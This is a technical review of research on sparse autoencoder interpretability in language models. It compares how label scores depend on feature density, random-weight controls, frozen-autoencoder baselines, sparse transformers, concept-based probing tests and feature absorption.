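Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for the contrary claim that wider autoencoders have less interpretable features because the features become too fine-grained. The original result was not about width alone. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts, with one vector per abstract. They concentrated on three autoencoders, with 16 of 3,072 features active, 32 of 6,144, and 64 of 9,216. Label scores were higher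 when there were fewer features in total and fewer active. They thought this was "likely" because the features were coarser and easier to identify, but they did not test that explanation separately.

The features in the larger autoencoders did not fire less often. The average firing rate was 0.52% for the first two autoencoders and 0.69% for the third. The geometric mean, which better represents a typical feature, was about twice as high in the third as in the first. The features may have become more specific in meaning, but this result is not evidence that firing less often makes features harder to label.

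| | Karvonen and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the autoencoder | Activations at each token | One embedding per abstract |
| What increased | Width, over the same range of L0 | Width and L0 together |
| Average firing rate | Fell | Level, then rose |
| Active test examples | Mostly strong activations | Random activations |
| Inactive test examples | Passages from varied text | Abstracts from the same field |
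| Test examples per feature | 14 | 6 |

The choice of active examples could explain much of the disagreement. O'Neill and colleagues wrote each label from the five abstracts that activated a feature most, but tested it on three random abstracts that activated it. With 64 active features per abstract instead of 16, the average activation fell by more than half, and more of the activations were weak. A label based on the strongest examples will often fit weak ones badly. SAEBench mostly tests stronger activations, so this problem affects it less.

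The inactive examples in the abstracts study were also harder, since a label such as "Gibbs sampling" had to exclude other machine-learning papers rather than random text. The scores were coarse because each was a correlation between a language model's confidence and the true answer on just six abstracts, and one fully confident mistake lowers a perfect correlation to 0.71. Across the autoencoders, the median feature score ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics. The scores therefore differed more between the two fields than between the autoencoders.

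Muhamed and colleagues have stronger evidence that broader features can be easier to label, from autoencoders that all had 16,384 features. They fine-tuned these on physics-related text, some with the usual average loss and others with a tilted loss:

$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $t$ controls how much the worst examples count. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the average loss is 2, but the tilted loss with $t = 10$ is 2.93. Training therefore concentrates on the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs worst.

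Features trained with the tilted loss fired more broadly, and their labels predicted activity better on a test with five active and five inactive passages. Fine-tuning on the same text with the ordinary loss did not improve label scores over a baseline trained on general web text, so the text alone does not explain the improvement. Muhamed and colleagues interpret the result as a benefit of coarser features. This is plausible, but the tilted loss may also have changed the features' directions, so the result does not show that firing more often caused the higher scores.

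### Features active on more than a tenth of tokens

Most sparse autoencoders have some features that are active on a large share of tokens, even though training encourages sparsity. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers have tried to eliminate them with an extra training penalty.

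Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are just an artefact of training. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then removed the subspace spanned by its dense features' directions from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on what remained learned virtually no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features still appeared. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. The model's activations evidently contain information present on many tokens, which the autoencoder needs dense features to reconstruct.

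Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. If that quantity is above its usual value on half of all tokens and below it on the rest, each feature can be active on up to half of the tokens. Each feature then fires often because the quantity always has some value, not because the feature responds to many unrelated things.

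Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes:

- Position features follow the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Adding extra line breaks as formatting does not affect the paragraph features, so they seem to follow real paragraph breaks.
- Context-binding features follow whichever topic is currently active, so their meaning changes between texts. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
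- Nullspace features represent directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of them instead affect entropy, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
- Alphabet features make the model more or less likely to predict tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Meaningful-word features respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" and "in".
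- Principal-component features reconstruct the direction along which activations vary most. One pair accounts for most of this direction, but its meaning is unknown.

Sun and colleagues tested the context-binding features by steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction while it generates text. A language model then judged which feature in a pair the new text matched. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, the judging model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples of each feature came from the same context, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. These features therefore seem to have a function but no fixed topic that could serve as a label. The team could not rule out that the features represent general properties that are hard to describe.

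The entropy features work through RMSNorm, a step that divides the residual-stream vector by its overall size before the model makes its prediction. A direction with almost no direct effect on the prediction can still change that size, and so make the model more or less confident. When Sun and colleagues removed one nullspace direction, the entropy of the model's predictions fell. It fell much less when they held the RMSNorm scaling fixed, which supports this explanation.

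Alphabet features are the clearest examples of broad features with short, accurate labels. One feature for the letter R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A narrower feature for tokens beginning with "br" is active on 0.6% of tokens, and 91 of its top 100 begin with B. The broader feature's label is at least as accurate, but it describes the tokens the feature promotes rather than the text that activates it.

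Standard label tests are likely to miss this because they use only the input text. Detection also needs passages where the feature is inactive, and a dense feature can leave few of them. If a feature fired independently on 10% of tokens, it would be active in 97% of 32-token passages, though real activations cluster, so the true figure will vary.

Dense features are also more important than you would expect from their number. In layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet features make up 20% of all dense features, so there are about 105 in total. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so an average of more than ten are active per token.

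However, more than half of the dense features remain unexplained, and some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment does not rule this out, because it shows that the dense subspace is real but not that each dense feature corresponds to something the model represents. Several features that often fire together could reconstruct the subspace accurately even if none of them matched a true feature.

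### Features that fire less than once in a million tokens

Bricken and colleagues could almost never interpret the rarest features, so narrowness does not guarantee a good label. A feature that fired just under once per million tokens would still have had nearly 100 activations in their 100 million examples. That should be enough to reveal a simple pattern, so having too few examples is probably not the only reason these features were hard to interpret.

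Automated scores usually provide little information about such features. SAEBench collects activations from 2 million tokens, so a feature that fires once per million tokens would be active about twice. The test needs four passages in which the feature is active, in addition to those used to write the label. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows the SAEBench procedure, discards a feature if it has no activations left after its strongest ones are set aside. A wide dictionary could therefore contain many extremely rare and meaningless features without lowering its average score. This doesn't affect the typical feature, which would be active about 2,400 times in the sample at a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 80.

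A feature can also be extremely rare because its concept is rare. Muhamed and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. They also cite an estimate that a sparse autoencoder might need a billion features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Muhamed and colleagues instead made the concepts less rare during training. Starting from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text and fine-tuned an existing autoencoder on it. They then checked which tokens from physics papers were among the ten tokens that at least one feature promoted most. This autoencoder covered more of the rare tokens than one fine-tuned on general web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms. The test measures which tokens the features promote,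 not how well labels predict when the features fire. But the result suggests that some features that almost never fire on general text could still have a clear meaning, and that text from the right field would provide enough examples to find it.

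## Experiments with random weights and with sparsity alone

Suppose an autoencoder has a feature that fires only on the word "papers". The feature is narrow and easy to label, but there are several possible explanations for it. The language model may have learned something about papers in training. The feature may instead reflect only the text, because every occurrence of a word enters the model as the same vector, which could stand out in the activations of an untrained model too. Sparse selection alone could also produce such a feature, if the inputs that lie furthest along an arbitrary direction tend to resemble one another. A high label score is consistent with all three explanations, so to distinguish them researchers have randomised the language model, randomised parts of the autoencoder, and trained a language model that has sparse neurons and no autoencoder.

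### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

As a control, Bricken and colleagues (2023) shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys what the model has learned, so any pattern the autoencoder finds must come from the text or the architecture.

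Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers found no interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

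The automated scores seemed to contradict this, because when Claude predicted activations from written labels, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. To find out why, Bricken and colleagues called a feature "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 examples from its top activation interval. Single-token features are trivial to label, and the shuffled model had more of them. Its single-token features were also purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest. Among the other features, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

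Comparing medians can be misleading when two models have different shares of single-token features. Suppose single-token features always score 0.9, and other features score 0.6 in the trained model and 0.3 in the shuffled one. If 30% of the trained model's features and 60% of the shuffled model's are single-token, the medians are 0.6 and 0.9. The shuffled model has the higher median even though its single-token features score the same as the trained model's and its other features score lower.

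Human raters scored the trained model's features higher, partly because the rubric included points for sensible effects on the output, which features in a model with shuffled weights cannot have. For the same reason, Claude did no better than chance when it used the labels of the shuffled model's features to judge which next tokens those features make more likely.

### Random versions of larger models

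Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later one puts the emphasis on the metrics, which is a better description of the result. They compared the trained models with several altered versions:

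- The "step 0" version has the weights that Pythia had before any training.
- One re-randomised version replaces every weight matrix with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Another does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the matrix that produces predictions at its output.
- The control keeps all the trained weights but gives every token a fresh random vector each time it occurs, so the same word never enters the model in the same way twice.

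They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with 64 features per dimension and 32 features active on each token. In Pythia-70M the average feature therefore fires on one token in 1,024 whether the model is trained or random, so only the pattern of activity can differ between the two.

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. They reported the probability that the judging model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The pattern also held when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text and varied the width on Pythia-160M between 16 and 128 features per dimension.

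The main exception was in the smallest models, such as Pythia-70M, where the random versions scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as models grew. Karvonen and colleagues made the same comparison on Pythia-1B and found slightly higher scores for the trained model. These differences are small, given that randomizing the weights removes all of a model's training.

The control shows that the scoring is strict enough to reject some activity. It doesn't show which information raises the random models' scores, because random input vectors remove almost all information about the text at once. A control that kept each token's identity but removed its context would be more informative.

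Label scores also depended little on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tried an autoencoder with only two features per dimension and four active features per token. Its reconstructions were clearly worse than those of their usual design, but its label scores were similar.

### Why random models have sparse structure

It may seem odd that a random network has any structure for an autoencoder to find. Part of the explanation is that multiplying by a random matrix preserves sparse sums. If the input to a layer is $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, with few of the strengths $a_j$ above zero, then

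$$Wx = \sum_j a_j \,(W f_j)$$

Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the directions of the features but not their strengths, so an autoencoder trained on $Wx$ could in principle find the same features as one trained on $x$. If the input consists of one vector per token, those features would be tokens.

A transformer also has nonlinear steps, which could destroy this structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random MLP and found that the outputs were easier to reconstruct from a few active features than the word vectors themselves. In another test, artificial data with known sparse features was much easier to reconstruct sparsely than Gaussian noise, but the difference nearly disappeared after both had gone through the random MLP. Random networks may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. The researchers did not determine which effect matters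 more in a random transformer.

### Features that depend on more than one token

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper's first version, one commenter offered an explanation for the similar scores, pointing out that single-token features are the easiest to label and that all three random-model examples in the appendix were of this kind. The current version gives nine examples from random models, and in each the strongest activations shown are all on one token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "small".

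Some labels for these features are surprisingly poor. One feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. So automated labelling can miss even a trivial pattern, although single-token features evidently score well on average.

Heap and colleagues proposed a measure that separates such features from more abstract ones. It takes the passages that activate a feature most and calculates the share $p_t$ of the feature's total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

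$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from early layers to later ones, as expected if later features depend less on the exact word. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy was highest in the control, whose features were the hardest to label. High entropy therefore does not by itself indicate an abstract concept, since a feature that fired on arbitrary tokens would also have it.

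Combining entropy with label score is more useful. In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on more varied tokens tended to have lower label scores. This tendency was weaker in the trained model, which was the only version with features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. These features are the best evidence in the study that an autoencoder finds something the model learned.

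Entropy can still understate how abstract some features are. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose would have an entropy near 0 because it fires mainly on one word, although identifying the prose as mathematical requires context. A better measure of abstractness would also account for how well the current token alone predicts the feature's activity.

The 2023 study and the one by Heap and colleagues largely agree that average label scores do not reliably separate trained from random models, because random models have many single-token features. Trained and random models differ in the features that respond to more than one token. Heap and colleagues say the 2023 study found that automated scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models, and suggest that model size may explain why their own results differ. But the 2023 study's appendix reports a higher median score for the shuffled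 model than for the trained one.

Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones better. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the trained Pythia-1B did much better at sparse probing and at removing spurious correlations than those trained on a version with random weights. They warned that these comparisons can mislead because even a classifier with access to all the activations is usually less accurate on a random model. Part of the gap may therefore come from information missing from the random model's activations rather than from worse features. The random model's autoencoders scored higher on another test, which measures whether removing features disrupts one concept without disrupting others.

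### Autoencoders with random parts

Experiments with random models show what an autoencoder can find without a trained language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and prevented the autoencoder from learning some of its own directions. They worked mainly on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text. At an L0 of 160, which they used for label scores, the average feature fires on one token in 461.

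Two of their three designs restrict the decoder, and the third restricts the encoder:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, while the encoder learns freely.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again learns freely.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random detector directions. Training can adjust only the thresholds for activation and the decoder.

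To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, excluding those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini labeled each feature based on up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly. In a separate run, it used the label to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. With BatchTopK, the average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

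The gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is too small to interpret with confidence. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 200 features has a standard error of 0.01, and each score comes from a single training run. The other measures use three runs per design:

| BatchTopK design | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
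| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test replaces some of the feature activations for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts about the city unchanged, such as the language people speak there. The soft-frozen autoencoder performed as well on this test as the fully trained one.

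In significance tests by Korznikov and colleagues across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoder did better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Their summary that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is therefore too strong as a general description. But the baselines still come close enough that a good score on one of these measures is weak evidence that the autoencoder's directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from synthetic data, where most designs explained much of the variance but recovered few true features.

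### What a frozen autoencoder can still learn

The soft-frozen result would be most damaging if the decoder's directions were effectively random, as Korznikov and colleagues argue they are. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the probability that a given true feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. A soft-frozen decoder therefore has essentially no chance of matching that feature exactly.

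That calculation rules out an exact match but leaves room for a great deal of learning. Any direction $d_i$ with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r_i$ has the form

$$d_i = 0.8\,r_i + 0.6\,u_i$$

where $u_i$ has length one and is perpendicular to $r_i$. The lengths are consistent because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Training can choose $u_i$ freely among the perpendicular directions. If it points along a true feature, the decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the learned part is nearly 30 times larger than chance would produce. In terms of angle, the decoder direction can turn by 37 degrees.

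Several features together could represent a true feature more accurately than any one of them alone. Suppose ten features have the same learned part and all fire with an activation of 1. Their learned parts add up to a length of 6, but their random parts point in different directions, so they add up to a length of only about 2.5. The constraint permits this, but nobody has shown that soft-frozen autoencoders work this way.

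Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.95, variance explained fell to 69.1%, sparse probing to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681. At this limit, the learned part can still have a length of 0.31, about 15 times the typical random value. They did not report label scores for the stricter limits.

Chanin's audit showed that label scores depend only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and it learns freely in both decoder designs, so freezing the decoder reveals little about label scores. The two decoder baselines therefore show that label scores cannot validate a feature's decoder direction, but not that the features' patterns of activity are random.

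The frozen encoder is a better test of sparse selection because its detector directions are random. About 30% of its features have labels that are right more than 70% of the time, so the strongest activations along a random direction do sometimes form a recognisable pattern. But labels for the rest are right at most 70% of the time, compared with an average of 90% for the fully trained autoencoder, so learning the detector directions evidently makes features much easier to label.

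Korznikov and colleagues show examples that are more impressive than this average, such as features for deadlines and future events, for measurements, and for kindness, but they picked these from the features with the best scores. Measuring what sparse selection adds would also require scores for the same random directions without any threshold, which the study does not include.

In a less formal test on the image-and-text model CLIP, the team compared trained autoencoders with ones whose weights were entirely random. They chose features active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and looked at images that activated them at several levels. Some trained features in two of the four layers had clearer meanings, while many in the other two were ambiguous. All the features were narrow, so narrowness was not enough to make them coherent.

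### A language model with sparse neurons

A more direct way to test sparsity is to build it into the language model and score the model's own neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In the sparse models, each MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}\,x)\right)$$

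so only the $K$ most active neurons in a layer contribute to its output. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and lets eight of them fire on each token. The average neuron therefore fires on one token in 1,024.

GPT-4o-mini labeled 100 random neurons from each model, basing each label on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used the label to classify ten passages that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

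| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Label score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, small | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The first two models have the same architecture apart from the TopK rule, and the same number of neurons, random seed, and training text in the same order, so the rule must account for the 0.20 difference in their scores, apart from chance. Making the dense model 32 times wider raised the score by only half as much. Comparisons between autoencoder features and neurons are less controlled, so this experiment is the most direct evidence so far that imposing sparsity makes units easier to label.

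However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of narrowness, because the TopK rule was in place throughout training. The rule made each neuron fire less often, but it also changed what the neurons learned to detect. To separate these effects, one could keep only the eight most active neurons on each token in the dense model of the same width, then score its neurons again. Korznikov and colleagues do not report this test. If the score rose to nearly 0.87, silencing weak activity would explain most of the benefit, as Ye and colleagues' results on Gemma suggest. If it stayed near 0.67, the TopK model's neurons must have learned better directions.

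The scoring method may also contribute to the gap, because inactive passages are easier to recognise for units that rarely fire. All the models share one seed, so the confidence intervals reflect the small sample of neurons but not variation between training runs.

The result also seems to conflict with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that neurons trained to be sparse remained polysemantic. Both can be true, because average scores can improve greatly without every neuron having a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues also trained their models on a broad mixture of text that included code, scientific papers and many languages, while a neuron in a TinyStories model has far fewer unrelated things to respond to. Korznikov and colleagues describe all 20 neurons they sampled for closer inspection as specific and interpretable, including neurons for loud noises, verbs of planning, and the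 lesson at the end of a story. Neurons in larger models trained on ordinary text might be less specific and harder to interpret.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested what happens when the same computation has to fit into fewer neurons. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, then measured each dense neuron's average activity when each sparse neuron fired. For a typical dense neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis attributes polysemantic neurons to this kind of compression. However, the dense layer differs from the sparse one in both width and sparsity, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the mixing.

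The sparse model can also be used to test whether an autoencoder recovers units known to be part of the computation. Each sparse neuron adds a fixed vector to the layer's output when it fires, so the output is the kind of sparse sum that autoencoders are designed to decompose. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder on this output with the correct width of 8,192 and the correct L0 of 8. On average, the closest decoder direction to a neuron's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions. A transcoder, which predicts the same output from the layer's input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder found part of the structure but did not reproduce the units accurately, even though they were sparse and mostly interpretable.

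## Tests against concepts that people have defined

Researchers can start with a known concept, such as words that begin with S, instead of starting with a feature and looking for a label. They then check whether any feature is active on examples of the concept and on little else. This shows which examples a feature misses, something label tests seldom reveal.

### How well activations separate known categories

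Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of a model's hidden state. They used five datasets with labelled categories, including parts of speech, news topics and the 14 classes of encyclopedia entries in DBpedia. For each category, they took the 80 features and the 80 coordinates with the highest average activation. In Gemma 2 2B, all four parts of speech shared about 38% of their top 80 coordinates, and about 18% of their top 80 features from an autoencoder with a width of 16,000.

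Counting shared units is crude, because a unit can be active on two categories at clearly different strengths. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore defined a separability score that compares whole distributions of activations. Let $p_{j,i}$ be the distribution of unit $j$'s activations on category $i$, let $k$ be the number of categories, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. The unit's score is

$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\left[H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{j,i}\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_{j,i})\right]}$$

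The expression in square brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about which category is present, if all categories are equally common. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, suppose an on-off unit is active on 80% of one category and 20% of another. Its entropy is 1 bit across all inputs, because it is active on half of them, and 0.72 bits within each category. The difference is 0.28, and the score is its square root, 0.53.

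The average score on DBpedia was 0.405 for the base model's coordinates, 0.621 for the autoencoder with 16,000 features and 0.680 for the one with 65,000. Scores also rose on the other four datasets, though the rise was smaller for emotions, from 0.322 to 0.446 with the wider autoencoder.

This gain may be overstated for two reasons. The comparison is with hidden-state coordinates, which are a weaker baseline than MLP neurons. The score also has a special rule that gives a unit the maximum of 1 if all its activations belong to a single category. A feature that is active on 1% of one category and never on the other scores 1 under this rule. It would score only 0.07 if the formula counted inactivity as a value, because it is inactive on nearly all inputs and so provides little information about the category. Rarely active features are more likely to qualify for the rule, so part of the gain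 could come from narrowness alone.

An experiment on removing concepts gives better evidence that the separation is useful. Fereidouni and colleagues reduced each activation according to the probability that it came from a target category, then measured how much more the model's performance fell on that category than on the others. This was more precise with features than with coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. But when they set the relevant features or coordinates to zero, features did better in only 19 of 40. This suggests that many features are still used for several categories and differ mainly in how strongly they respond to each.

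### Predicting a label from a few features

Sparse probing also starts from labelled concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a place is in Italy. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activations at the last token. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

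AUC, the measure of accuracy used here, is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. With plenty of balanced training data, the feature-based classifier had the highest AUC on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding it to the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average AUC on test data. The feature-based classifier gave no advantage on average when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, and it often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

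These results don't show that the features are hard to interpret, because a classifier on the raw activations can use every direction in the space. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage. The single best feature for each dataset is better evidence of whether features match concepts. For whether a historical figure was male, the best feature was one for references to women, which is a sensible match. For places in Italy, the best feature had an AUC of 0.989 but an automated label of "names of researchers and scientific authors", so the feature evidently matched the concept better than its label did.

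Other features predicted the labels for unrelated reasons. One that responded to strings of numbers had an AUC of 0.782 for identifying headlines from the Obama administration. Another, which fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, had an AUC of 0.82 for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A feature can therefore score well on a labelled dataset without representing the labelled concept.

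Changing the type of text can show that a feature's label is too broad. A feature labeled "living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, fired in several languages.

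A feature can disagree with a dataset because the dataset's labels are wrong. One feature fired on ungrammatical sentences but agreed only moderately with a standard dataset of grammatical judgements, with an AUC of 0.76. Many of the sentences they disagreed on were ungrammatical but labelled as correct. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the logistic regression could have led them to the same errors in the dataset, so finding them did not require a sparse autoencoder.

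### When one concept becomes several features

The living-room feature covers only part of the concept its label names. Features like this become more common as autoencoders get wider, partly because of feature splitting, in which several specific features replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a small dictionary, three in a larger one, and many in still larger ones.

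The differences between the three features took some work to find. Two of them promoted almost the same next tokens, but one of the two fired on digits and made further digits less likely. This makes sense because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so "7" followed by "8" would normally be the single token "78". The third fired strongly on "ICAg", which is how base64 writes three spaces. When the researchers decoded the passages that activated it, all of them were readable text, usually computer code. The third feature therefore responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a category that is reasonable in hindsight but that few people would have thought to test.

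A concept split across several features can look badly represented if a test uses only one of them. Suppose three features each fire on a different third of all base64 text and on nothing else. Each has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 33%, so its F1 score is 0.5, although together they cover the concept perfectly. Such splitting does little harm if one can find all the features, which is easy if each has a clear meaning.

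*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The autoencoders split some properties that are either present or absent into many small features, which were narrower than the original property but had no clear interpretation.

### Absorption

Splitting can also leave the general feature in place but inactive on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this "feature absorption" and shows why a sparsity penalty encourages it.

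Suppose a model has two true features, "starts with S" and the word "short", whose directions are the perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$. Because "short" starts with S, it always produces the activation vector $f_1 + f_2$, while other words that start with S produce $f_1$ alone. The natural dictionary has one feature along each direction, so both features fire on "short".

The autoencoder can save a feature by changing what the "short" feature contributes to the reconstruction. Let its decoder direction be $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, and change the encoder direction of the S feature from $f_1$ to $f_1 - \delta f_2$. On "short", the "short" feature still has an activation of 1, but the S feature's activation falls to

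$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$$

The reconstruction is still exact, because

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

Nothing changes on other S words, because $f_2$ is absent from them. If "short" occurs with probability $p$ and other S words with probability $q$, the average sum of the two activations is $p(2-\delta) + q$. This is smallest at $\delta = 1$, when the S feature doesn't activate on "short". With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.20$, the average falls from 0.30 at $\delta = 0$ to 0.25 at $\delta = 1$. Requiring decoder directions to have length one makes the reduction smaller, as in the earlier L1 calculation for merged features, but doesn't remove it. Counting active features also favors $\delta = 1$, because "short" then needs one feature instead of two.

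At $\delta = 1$, the S feature has come to detect words that start with S, except "short". A reader who looked only at the passages that activate it would see nothing but S words, so they would think the feature was perfectly specific and miss the exception.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training autoencoders on artificial data with four true features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. Absorption was often partial in more realistic versions. For example, when the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time instead of always, the parent's learned feature still fired on inputs containing both, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. A larger artificial example with a BatchTopK autoencoder also showed absorption, so the L1 penalty is not the only cause.

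### First letters in trained models

Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check the first letter of a word. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of single tokens, and used the model's activations to train a linear classifier for each letter. They compared these classifiers with the best-matching features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma models. No autoencoder's features were as accurate as the classifiers. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

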